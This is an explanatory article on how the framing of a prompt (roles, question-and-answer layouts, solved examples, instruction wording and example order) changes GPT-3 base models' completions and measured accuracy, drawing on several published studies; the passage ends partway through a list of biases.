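# How prompt framing changes GPT-3's answers: roles, hints and text completion

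## What is GPT-3, and what does it mean that it continues text?

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI, an American AI company, released in 2020. A user gives it a piece of text, called the prompt, and it produces text to follow, called the completion. OpenAI trained it on web pages and books to do only this. People also asked it questions, and they soon noticed that the answer depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. When the prompt contained only a question, GPT-3 could produce a fluent but unrelated passage. It often gave a good answer when the same question followed a line that introduced an expert, appeared in a list of questions with answers, or came with a note that "I don't know" was an acceptable reply.

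The frame of a prompt is everything in it besides the question, such as a role, a layout, solved examples, or a hint about acceptable answers. Researchers have measured how frames affect GPT-3's answers, but they disagree about what the measurements prove. A wrong answer may mean that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge, or only that some other text was a more likely continuation of that prompt. Telling these apart requires some understanding of how the model gets from prompt to completion, and of which model a researcher meant by "GPT-3", since several had that name.

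### Tokens and the probability of a text

GPT-3 handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It splits text the same way as its predecessor, GPT-2, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. To build GPT-2's vocabulary, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, started with the 256 possible bytes, which can encode text in any script, and merged sequences that often occur together into longer units, ending with 50,257 entries. A common word is usually one token, often including the space before it, while a rare name is split into several.

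For any run of tokens, the model computes a probability for each of these entries to come next. That list of probabilities is its whole output. The probability of a longer text follows by multiplication, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second, and the bar means "given". Each factor is one next-token prediction based on all the earlier text.

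During training, OpenAI ran existing text through the model and adjusted its 175 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The training covered 300 billion tokens. About 60% of them came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 22% from WebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Two collections of books supplied 16% and English Wikipedia 3%. Brown and colleagues used the collections they considered better more heavily than their sizes alone would dictate, so the model went through Wikipedia more than three times but through less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

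Radford and colleagues speculated that a model trained to predict the next word might learn to translate or answer trivia questions, because ordinary web text is full of people doing such tasks in passing. In one page from GPT-2's training text, a man named Burr says he hates the word "perfume" but finds it somewhat better in French, as "parfum". A model that predicts "parfum" well there has learned a little French. They then tested the idea. With a document and some questions about it as the prompt, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a reading test in the form of a conversation. GPT-3 later scored 81.5 with no solved examples in its prompt.

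A system that does many jobs has to take account of the task as well as the input, which Radford and colleagues write as p(output | input, task). A language model receives both as text. Its output therefore depends on the question, instruction, role and layout together, and a base model, meaning one trained only to predict the next token, has no separate input for the part that the user wants answered.

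### From probabilities to a completion

One of the first published calls to GPT-3 consisted of the prompt "This is a test" and a limit of five tokens. It returned " of reading speed. You". The model computed probabilities for the token after "test", and the software around it drew " of" from them. The software then added " of" to the text and ran the model again on the longer version, which gave " reading". It repeated this for " speed", the full stop and " You", then stopped in mid-sentence because it had reached the limit.

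Any particular completion is very improbable. Suppose the five tokens had probabilities of 5%, 0.2%, 3%, 20% and 2%, which are invented but plausible figures. The probability of the whole completion would be their product, about one in eighty million. A second run of the same prompt would almost certainly have produced something else, perhaps about an emergency broadcast, so a single completion is weak evidence of what GPT-3 does with a prompt.

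How far the runs differ depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks tokens other than the most probable one. The model first gives every token l a raw score u_l. At temperature t, the software turns the scores into probabilities with this formula, in which the sum runs over all tokens k in the vocabulary:

P(token l) = exp(u_l / t) / Σ exp(u_k / t)

This means raising each original probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, these become roughly 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5, and flatten to roughly 47%, 33% and 19% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs give the same completion. A low temperature suits questions with one right answer, and a high one suits fiction.

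The most probable text is not the best text, at least in open-ended writing. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. They first used beam search, a method that tracks many candidate continuations and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. The resulting text soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university. When they instead drew at random from the model's full probabilities, they got a passage about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" that quickly became incoherent.

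Both failures happen because the completion becomes part of the text to be continued. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable. With random drawing, each of the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens has a negligible chance of being drawn, but together they turn up often enough to derail a passage, and the model then continues from the derailed text. Holtzman and colleagues' remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share p, such as 95%. OpenAI offered it to GPT-3's users as the "top p" setting.

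Another setting, "best of", had the software generate n completions separately and return the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Where a question has one right answer, this can help when a single sample would have happened to be wrong. But the setting ranks completions by probability, so a widespread misconception can beat a correct answer. With poetry, it tended to bring back the loops or return verses that the model had memorised. At a temperature of zero it has no effect, because all n completions are the same.

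Brown and colleagues used different methods in their own tests. On multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the listed options and counted the most probable one as its answer, without having it write anything. For free answers, they used beam search with four candidates. The answer counted in a benchmark can therefore differ from a completion that someone copied from a screen, even if the model and the prompt were identical.

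### The Playground

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outsiders on 11 June 2020 through an API, a service that other people's programs can call over the internet. OpenAI (2020) described it as a "text in, text out" interface whose completions would attempt "to match the pattern you gave it". Users had to apply for access. OpenAI did not publish the model's weights (its trained parameters), and said this was partly because it could respond to misuse more easily if the model stayed on its own servers.

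The API came with the Playground, a web page for trying prompts by hand. A guide called *OpenAI GPT* shows the page as it looked in November 2020, with one window for both prompt and completion, a bar for saved presets, some settings and a Submit button. When the user typed some text and pressed the button, GPT-3 continued it from where they had stopped. Because the page had no separate places for a question and a reply, a user who wanted the text to look like an interview had to type that format themselves, including the names and colons. They could also edit GPT-3's lines as freely as their own before pressing the button again.

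The page changed little over the next two years. When the programmer Simon Willison explained it to newcomers in June 2022, he told them that only the text box and the Submit button mattered, and that he left the settings alone for 99% of his own queries. His first suggested prompt was "Three reasons to start a succulent garden". This reads like the heading of an article rather than a question or a command, and a list of three reasons would normally follow it.

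### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

The "shots" in these terms are solved examples in the prompt. In Brown and colleagues' few-shot setting, the prompt contained solved examples, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by an English sentence for GPT-3 to complete with its translation. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could process at once. A one-shot prompt had a single example, and a zero-shot prompt had only a description of the task in ordinary language.

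The model's parameters did not change in any of these settings. This separates few-shot prompting from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further, usually on thousands of examples, and produces a different model. Brown and colleagues called the few-shot effect "learning", but left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the prompt or recognised one from its training.

Examples helped GPT-3 much more on some sets of questions than on others. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 64.3% correct with no examples and 71.2% with many. On WebQuestions, another such set, its score rose from 14.4% to 41.5%. The examples probably didn't supply the facts needed for such a large gain, since they were answers to other questions. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training text,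 and that the examples showed it what kind of answer to give. They also thought the zero-shot setting, in which GPT-3 gets no examples, was "unfairly hard" in some cases, even for a person. For instance, someone told to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash may not know what columns to include.

Later authors often call any prompt without solved examples "zero-shot", even if its frame includes long instructions or an elaborate role.

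### Several models called GPT-3

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and called the largest simply "GPT-3". OpenAI sold four base models through the API, in ascending order of power: ada, babbage, curie and davinci. They differed a good deal in both power and price. By 2023, davinci cost fifty times as much per token as ada. People writing about GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 usually meant davinci.

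OpenAI later released models that it had also trained to follow instructions, such as text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Despite the shared name, not all of them were the original davinci with extra training. People used these instruction-tuned models through the same text box as davinci, and text-davinci-002 cost the same. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its record of withdrawn models, lists the two kinds under separate headings, "Base GPT models" and "InstructGPT models". But people went on calling all of them GPT-3, and few who posted completions online distinguished between the two kinds.

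This matters when two findings about "GPT-3" seem to clash. A 2020 experiment that needed an elaborate frame to get a sensible answer probably used davinci. A 2022 experiment that got a sensible answer to the bare question may well have used text-davinci-002, in which case the two findings don't contradict each other. The names are also easy to confuse, because in 2023 OpenAI released davinci-002, which is a base model, unlike text-davinci-002. On its model page, *davinci-002*, OpenAI describes it as a replacement for the old curie and davinci, and notes that such base models "are not trained with instruction following".

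| Models | Kind | OpenAI ended access |
|---|---|---|
| ada, babbage, curie, davinci | base | 4 January 2024 |
| text-davinci-001, -002 and -003 | instruction-tuned | 4 January 2024 |
| babbage-002, davinci-002 | base, replacing the first row | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | instruction-tuned, replacing the second row | 28 September 2026 |

As of late 2026, OpenAI no longer generally offers any of these models. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) confirms that the last three were shut down on schedule in September. Versions that customers had fine-tuned from babbage-002 and davinci-002 were due to shut down on 23 October. By November, OpenAI's list of models still running but due for retirement included no GPT-3 models. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Microsoft, which sold the same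 models through its Azure cloud service, kept the original four running a little longer, until 14 June 2024.

OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* (July 2023) that requests for "davinci" would switch automatically to davinci-002 in January 2024. The same script could therefore use one model in December and another in January, which can mislead anyone comparing results across that date. Outside researchers have no copy of the original davinci, so anyone who doubts a completion from 2020 has to rely on the prompt and settings, if its author recorded them.

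## Why can a bare question produce fluent but irrelevant text?

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes GPT-3's faults partly to its training, which taught it to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user wanted. In its example, the prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." Instead of answering, GPT-3 wrote four more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, each for a six-year-old.

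Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, told the news site Axios that the model was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage" (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022). On a random web page, a one-line request like this could easily be an item in a list, such as a teacher's set of writing exercises, and the text after it would be another item.

### A prompt as evidence about its document

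GPT-3's training text included recipes, forum arguments, exam papers and novels. To predict the next token well, the model had to use clues about the kind of document it was processing. After "Preheat the oven", for instance, a list of cooking steps is likely. GPT-3 processes a user's prompt in the same way. Nothing marks the prompt as text that a person has just typed and wants answered, so the model can infer the kind of document only from the wording and layout. A short prompt fits many kinds, and the model spreads its predictions over all of them.

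Reynolds and McDonell (2021) wrote in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that GPT-3's probabilities for a given prompt cover "the ways any person could continue that prompt", in any setting where that person might plausibly be writing. They warned against picturing the model as one person continuing the prompt. Two completions of an ambiguous prompt can therefore differ as much as the writing of two strangers.

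Suppose the whole prompt is "How many eyes does a horse have?" and only three kinds of document could contain this question, with the weights below. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of document | Weight after the bare question | Weight with "Q:" and "A:" added | Chance that an answer comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of quiz questions | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Joke | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Question-and-answer page | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

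To find the overall chance of an answer, multiply each weight by the chance in the last column and add the results. For the bare question this gives

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.275

so GPT-3 would answer in little more than a quarter of runs. Almost half of the total probability (0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475) goes to the other things that can follow a question in a quiz list, which will mostly be more questions. A lower temperature might even make matters worse, since the most probable tokens may well begin the next quiz question.

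Now put the question between "Q:" and "A:". Most of the weight moves to the question-and-answer page, and the sum becomes

0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.725

The frame changes only the likely source of the text. It contains no information about horses, and the model is the same in both cases.

The weights change by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, which multiplies each kind of document's old weight by the probability of seeing the new evidence in that kind of document. Under the invented figures, "Q:" and "A:" are 2.5 times as likely to surround this question in a joke as in a quiz list, and 30 times as likely on a question-and-answer page. Multiplying the old weights of 0.5 for the quiz list, 0.2 for the joke and 0.3 for the question-and-answer page by 1, 2.5 and 30 gives 0.5, 0.5 and 9, which rescale to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9.

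If anything, this calculation underestimates the frame's effect, because it keeps the last column unchanged. Once the text ends in "A:", even a quiz or a joke will probably continue with some kind of answer.

The "Q:" and "A:" layout makes an answer likely, but not necessarily a sensible one. In AI Weirdness' *All your questions answered* (2020), a blogger used this layout to ask GPT-3 how many legs a horse has. All ten trials produced an answer. One was wrong, two were correct, and seven were correct but strange, such as "Four. You don't count the horse's nose as a leg." When the blogger asked how many eyes a horse has, only one answer in ten was right. Few people sincerely need to know how many legs a horse has, so the question itself may have made the prompt resemble a page of riddles.

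Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give the general form of the horse calculation:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

A "concept" here is a hidden property of a document that shapes its text, and the integral sums over all possible concepts. For instance, the concept behind short Wikipedia biographies makes a nationality likely after a name, and an occupation likely after that. The first factor depends on the prompt as well as the concept, an effect the horse example left out. The second factor is the weight of each concept given the prompt.

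Xie and colleagues used the formula to explain why solved examples help. GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability after the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Each line is further evidence for the same concept, and the evidence multiplies, even though real biographies don't jump from one person to the next like this. If each solved question-and-answer pair is four times as likely on a question-and-answer page as in the other documents of the horse example, three pairs multiply the odds in favour of that page by 64 and raise its weight from 0.3 to about 0.96.

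Xie and colleagues proved that, as examples accumulate, the model's predictions become as good as if it knew the right concept. The proof requires each example to add more information about the concept than is lost through the unnatural joins between examples. It also assumes that the model has learned its training text perfectly, and that a simple random process generated each document. They also trained small networks on artificial documents of this kind, and the networks did learn from examples in the prompt. This doesn't prove that GPT-3 computes such a sum internally, but the formula has held up as a description. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) starts from the same idea, that a prompt evokes concepts the model learned in training.

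A more direct test is to change only the apparent source of a question. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters on web pages with each page's domain name written above the text. They left the names out for the last tenth of the training so that the model would also work without them. They then gave it multiple-choice questions under different web addresses, with no solved examples. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% under the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% under the address of 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts.

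Changing the address changed the score by more than seven percentage points, although neither address contains any help with the questions. The test was multiple-choice, so the model couldn't lose points by changing the subject. The address changed which of the listed answers the model assigned the highest probability.

A clue like this works only if the model has learned from its training text what the clue signals. Gao and colleagues also tried invented addresses, such as one for a fictitious quiz site, on an ordinary model trained without domain names. The model's average score over ten tests rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%. The prompts already contained five solved examples, so the address may have had little to add. But a Wikipedia address did make the same model's free writing less toxic, so it had learned something about what text to expect under that name.

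The length of the prompt also matters. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compared models trained on artificial texts generated from sets of grammar rules, some with labels identifying the kind of text and some without. The models trained with labels were worse at working out the kind of text from a short unlabelled prompt, but did about as well as the others when the prompt was longer. A bare question is among the shortest useful prompts, so it gives a model little information about the kind of text to continue.

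### What GPT-3 wrote instead of answers

If GPT-3 is continuing the wrong document, its irrelevant completions should make sense as parts of some other document. Many reported examples do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, includes a French prompt requesting a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied, also in French, with three more story assignments, including one about a child whose imaginary friend enables him to travel in time. Another prompt contained a short computer program and asked what one of its variables was for. GPT-3 produced four options labelled A to D, as in a multiple-choice exam, then stopped. OpenAI's researchers chose the prompts to illustrate such behaviour but did not select among the completions.

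They also asked GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It first added another question, "What can you learn from socks?", and then a line beginning with "A :", in which eating socks brought a taste of enlightenment. Next it wrote a question marked "Q:" and its answer. The prompt had no such labels, but once GPT-3 had written one, the label became part of the text it was continuing, so it continued in a question-and-answer format. A few early tokens can determine what kind of document GPT-3 writes in the rest of the completion.

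An especially common response to a bare question is more questions. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) lists this among the behaviors of models without instruction tuning and suggests that the training data may contain lists of questions.

Translation produced different failures. Reynolds and McDonell reran a French-to-English translation prompt that Brown and colleagues had used to test GPT-3 without solved examples. Sometimes the model added another French sentence instead of an English one. At other times it produced blanks or underscores, as if for a student to fill in. A language worksheet is a plausible source for such a prompt, since worksheets often give an instruction to translate followed by a French sentence.

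Creative requests could also produce irrelevant text. One early user who wanted literary parodies found that GPT-3 would begin a parody and then switch to one-line reviews of famous novels, or to fan fiction with self-indulgent prefaces. A request to summarise the plot of *Harry Potter* in the style of Ernest Hemingway could return a dozen foul-mouthed reviews of twentieth-century literature. People who write about Hemingway's style online are often reviewing books, so GPT-3 had matched the topic and tone of a real kind of page, but not the kind the user wanted.

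In other cases, GPT-3 did a more common task than the one it was given. In *Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a passage and a question and asked whether the answer would be a number, a date or a span of text from the passage. GPT-3 often answered the question instead. When asked for an incorrect answer to "What is the capital of US?", it wrote "Washington, DC". In ordinary text, a question is far more often followed by its answer than by a classification or a deliberate mistake.

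Mishra and colleagues call this conventional-task bias. It accounted for 12% of the errors they fixed by rewording the instructions. Other errors also look like continuations of the wrong text. In 14% of the fixed cases, GPT-3 had repeated lines from the instructions, and in 9% it had run on into a follow-up task. The sample is small, since rewording fixed only about 24 of the 100 cases they examined. Their error analysis used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so some of the tendency to produce the usual continuation survived that training.

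### Repairing a prompt

Reynolds and McDonell show how to remove unwanted readings of a prompt one at a time. They start with "Translate French to English:" followed, on the same line, by a French sentence that begins "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi" ("My body is a transformer of the self"). GPT-3 most often fails by writing a second French sentence, because the instruction doesn't indicate how long the French passage is and most French sentences on the web are followed by another.

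Their first fix is to start a new line after the French sentence. This makes English more likely to follow, since a line break often marks the end of a passage, but the French text could still run over several lines. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" helps further, because it implies that the passage is only one sentence long. Quotation marks around the French show where it ends, although a longer French passage might contain quoted dialogue, and the closing mark could then end only a speech.

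The most reliable repair is a layout in which hardly anything except a translation could come next. The simplest version has "French:" and the sentence on one line and "English:" on the next. After "English:", another French sentence or a row of underscores would be out of place. Reynolds and McDonell don't give a success rate for each step, so the order of the repairs rests on their experience with the model. They did measure the final layout, and it raised the translation scores of two smaller GPT-3 models. Their other version ends with a masterful translator about to give the English, so the prompt also gives evidence about who is writing the translation.

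These repairs follow the rule that a prompt should fit the wanted continuation and rule out unwanted ones. Most people who write a prompt check only that it fits. "Translate French to English:" fits a translation, but it also fits a worksheet or the opening of a longer French passage. Mishra and colleagues used the same kind of repair when they wanted the type of an answer. They added "Answer either Number, Date or Span?" after the question, so the text ended with a request for one of three words.

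Solved examples can also rule out unwanted continuations. A text that has listed many French sentences with their English translations is unlikely to continue with anything else. A single example is weaker evidence, and when Reynolds and McDonell added one to the "French:" and "English:" layout, the translations got worse. The completions showed that GPT-3 was treating the example and the new sentence as parts of one story, so the example's meaning carried over into the translation.

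Adding instructions doesn't always help, because they are also part of the text that GPT-3 continues. Reynolds and McDonell warn that if a user who wants a thorough discussion asks GPT-3 to point out any mistakes, the result may be a comic dialogue in which the other speaker always finds the user wrong and grows more and more exasperated. A request to point out mistakes is a good way to begin such a scene.

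Imagining that the prompt arrived in an email from a stranger, with no other message, can help spot these problems in advance. It might look like a joke, spam, homework or the start of an article. If a person can't tell where such a text would appear, GPT-3 can't infer it either. The same test helps after a failure. If GPT-3 responds to the horse question with a knock-knock joke, the prompt probably looks like part of a joke, and the next version should look like something else.

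It also helps to work backwards from the wanted text and ask what would come just before it. A plain-language summary might follow the sentence "My second grader asked me what this passage means:", which makes a simple explanation the natural continuation without a command to summarise. The user whose parodies strayed fixed the problem by writing the first two or three sentences of one. GPT-3 finished that parody and then wrote more in the same pattern.

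### Tasks not attempted and tasks done badly

GPT-3 did not attempt the task when it replied to the moon-landing request with a list of other requests. A wrong number in reply to a question about a horse's eyes is at least an attempt at an answer. Both count as failures on a test, but they need different fixes. A better prompt may be enough to fix the moon-landing reply, whereas a clearer layout won't correct the other answer if GPT-3 hasn't learned how many eyes a horse has.

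An average score can hide the difference. Two models could both average 20 out of 100 on a translation test. One translates every sentence and earns about 20 points for each. The other translates half of the sentences, earning 40 points for each, and continues the rest in French, earning none. The second model is the better translator despite having the same average.

Reynolds and McDonell suspected that something similar had happened to GPT-3. They noticed that when it failed without solved examples, it often produced no translation at all. They predicted that with these cases removed, GPT-3 would score about as well with no examples as with 64. This remained a prediction, because their translation score was only an average over the whole set of sentences and they didn't count these cases. They recommended that testers publish scores both with and without the cases where the model hadn't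 attempted the task.

OpenAI's researchers made a similar distinction when they hired people to judge completions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how these labellers rated each completion's overall quality from 1 to 7 and separately marked, yes or no, whether it failed to follow the correct instruction or task.

A single completion isn't enough to tell whether a model can attempt a task. The same programming prompt that produced options A to D got a real answer from GPT-3 about half the time. We would expect this from the horse calculation, since the prompt fixes only the chance of an answer. A tester who wants to know how well GPT-3 explains programs should therefore run the prompt many times, count how many completions attempt an explanation, and grade only those.

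Some completions could be either bad answers or good continuations of another kind of text. OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It wrote that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. This looks like a failed attempt to answer the question, but it could also fit a nonsense story or a page of made-up science, and GPT-3 may have been writing one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* warns that such samples understate GPT-3's ability to answer questions, because the prompt had not put it into a question-answering mode.

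In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models newer than GPT-3 500 mathematics problems, first with nothing but the problem in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each completion was in the form of an answer, right or wrong, or merely continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered the bare problems least often. Both it and Llama 3.1 answered more often when the prompt also described a conversation between a user and an assistant.

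Unlike the other models in Liu and colleagues' test, the Qwen2.5 base models answered every bare problem. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developer, Alibaba, included many questions joined directly to their answers in the training text, which would make an answer the usual continuation of a bare question. The conversation frame that had helped DeepSeek and Llama lowered the average score of one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on five mathematics tests from 38.2% with no frame to 0.0%.

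## How much did wording and layout change GPT-3's measured accuracy?

Reynolds and McDonell compared their "French:" and "English:" layout with the prompt OpenAI had used for translation. With no solved examples in either prompt, the new layout raised the score by about half on one GPT-3 model and by more than three quarters on another. Other researchers changed the wording of instructions, the order of examples or the first few words of the answer. Some of these changes had no effect, and one raised accuracy by 61 percentage points, though most of that gain had little to do with layout.

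### A French-to-English test

Translation tests commonly use a score called BLEU, which IBM researchers devised in 2002. It measures how much of a machine's wording also appears in a human translation of the same text, counting single words and runs of two, three and four words:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also occur in the human version, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same share for runs of two, three and four neighbouring words. B is a penalty for translations that are too short. It equals 1 if the machine's version is at least as long as the human one, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths in words of the human and machine versions.

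If the human translation is "My body is a transformer of the self" and the model writes "My body is a transformer of itself", six of the model's seven words match, as do five of its six pairs, four of its five triples and three of its four runs of four. The fourth root of the product of these fractions is about 0.81, B is about 0.87 because the model's version is a word short, and the score is 70. A freer version, "I use my body to transform myself", would score zero because it shares no run of three words with the human one. Another French sentence or a row of underscores would also score zero. In practice, testers add up the counts over the whole test set before applying the formula.

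Reynolds and McDonell tested their prompts on Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller base models, and compared the results with the scores Brown and colleagues had published.

| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wording, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's wording, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's wording, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
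| "French:" and "English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "The masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |
| OpenAI's published score | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's published score | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's published score | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |

On Curie, the plain layout with no examples scored 33.3, compared with 27.9 for OpenAI's wording with ten examples. On Babbage, the plain layout scored slightly lower, at 23.5 compared with 25.1. Reynolds and McDonell write that the plain layout performs better than the ten-example prompt, but of their two models, this is true only of Curie.

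The prompt describing a masterful translator scored 3 points higher than the plain layout on Babbage and slightly lower on Curie. The gain on Babbage may not come from calling the translator masterful, since this prompt also replaces the two labels with full sentences. A test of the role would need a prompt with the same sentences but an ordinary translator.

None of these prompts matched OpenAI's published scores for 64 examples. Reynolds and McDonell also couldn't fully reproduce the published scores. Their rerun of the one-example prompt scored about 10 points below the published figure on Babbage and 7 below on Curie. They attributed the gaps to changes in the API or settings they didn't know about. One such setting could be beam search, which Brown and colleagues used for free-form answers.

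The models may also have been different. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of Babbage and Curie, and Reynolds and McDonell guessed that they had 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) lists the base models as having 0.3, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion, which would make Babbage the 1.3-billion model and Curie the 6.7-billion one. If so, Curie's results should be compared with the published scores in the Babbage column. The plain layout's 33.3 would then beat OpenAI's score with one example (31.6) and come within about 3 points of its score with 64 (36.4), a better result than Reynolds and McDonell claimed.

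### What solved examples do

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one it learned in training. Reynolds and McDonell argue that it mostly recognises tasks, which they call "task location". Ten pairs of translated sentences cover very little of French vocabulary and grammar, so a model that translates well after seeing them must have learned nearly all of its French in training.

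The best evidence for this in their table is the effect of adding ten examples to each layout. The examples raised the score by 9.2 points on both models with OpenAI's wording, but by only 0.6 points on Babbage and 0.1 on Curie with the plain layout. If the examples taught GPT-3 to translate, they should have helped in both cases. The small gains with the plain layout make more sense if the examples only showed that a translation should come next, since that layout already made this clear.

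OpenAI's published scores fit this account less well. They rise by 5 to 7 points between one example and 64, although one pair of sentences seems enough to identify the task. Reynolds and McDonell could reply that a single example is a poor guide. In the plain layout, one example did lower each model's score by more than 5 points, because content from the example ended up in the translation. But nobody tested the plain layout with 64 examples, so we can't tell from the table how much of the later gain is learning.

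A single example can also lower accuracy when the model simply copies its answer. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 one solved example of sorting news articles by topic, and its accuracy fell from 44.7% to 33.0%. The model often just repeated the example's topic. On the 175-billion-parameter model, however, one example raised average accuracy on all seven tasks tested. The largest gain was in sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, where accuracy rose from 22.0% to 79.3%. The warning that examples don't always help may therefore apply mainly to the smaller models, the only ones in the translation test.

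That test also covered just one task. Reynolds and McDonell report that small formatting changes improved most of OpenAI's worst prompts that had no examples, especially for question answering, but they give no scores for these.

### Rewriting the instructions

Mishra and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including writing questions, paraphrasing sentences and spotting inappropriate content. They took 12 tasks from Natural Instructions, a collection of crowdsourcing tasks and their instructions, and rewrote the instructions for GPT-3. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an output and a reference answer share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side.

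Their rewriting followed five rules:

- Replace abstract aims with patterns to copy. One original asked for long, interesting questions that are easy for humans and hard for machines. The new version told the model to use phrases such as "what may happen" and "why might".
- Turn paragraphs of requirements into lists, and "don't" into "do".
- Split a complicated task into several prompts. A request for a matched pair of fill-in-the-blank sentences became five smaller requests, beginning with one for two objects.
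- End with a statement of which outputs are allowed.
- Drop generic phrases such as "answer the following question" and describe the actual operation, for instance adding or subtracting two numbers.

Changes to wording and layout raised the average score of an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model from 44 to 58 when the prompt included five solved examples, and from 33 to 50 when it included none. Without examples, the gains varied by type of task, from 11 points for small edits to a sentence (69 to 80) to 26 points for checking tasks such as finding the words that two sentences share (13 to 39).

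Layout accounted for little of this. Mishra and colleagues also tried 12 layouts of the original instructions and kept the best one for each task, which raised the average only to 47 with examples and 37 without. Adding as many examples as would fit in the best layout, up to 32, raised the average to 50. The rewritten instructions reached the same score with no examples, and adding examples raised it by another 8 points.

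The comparison favours the new instructions partly because one of the researchers wrote them while testing them on GPT-3 with a few development examples, whereas the originals were meant for people. This took about 15 minutes per task and technique. Some of the new instructions also include advice on solving the task. For example, telling the model to add or subtract two numbers leaves it less to work out than telling it to answer a question. The 17-point difference therefore reflects both clearer wording and extra help.

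Rewriting the prompt also turned right answers into wrong ones in 4 of the 100 cases that Mishra and colleagues examined, each time because the model made a mistake in an early part of a split-up task and carried it into the later parts. Another 31 cases were wrong with either version.

### Order and label biases

Zhao and colleagues changed the order of the solved examples in the prompt, which most people would expect to make no difference. Their main test used film reviews, and each example was a review followed by "Positive" or "Negative". They counted the more probable of these two words as GPT-3's answer, so it couldn't be marked wrong for writing something other than an answer.

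Four examples can be ordered in 24 ways. The 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy ranged from 54.3%, hardly better than guessing, to 93.4%, depending on which four examples the prompt included and their order. With one pair of examples, accuracy was 88.5% when a review complaining about a Disney sequel came before one praising a quiet film, and 51.3% when the order was reversed.

They traced the swings to three biases:

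- GPT-3 favours answers that occur often in the prompt. In a test of factual recall with four examples, half of its answers repeated one of the four answers above, about twice as often as was correct.
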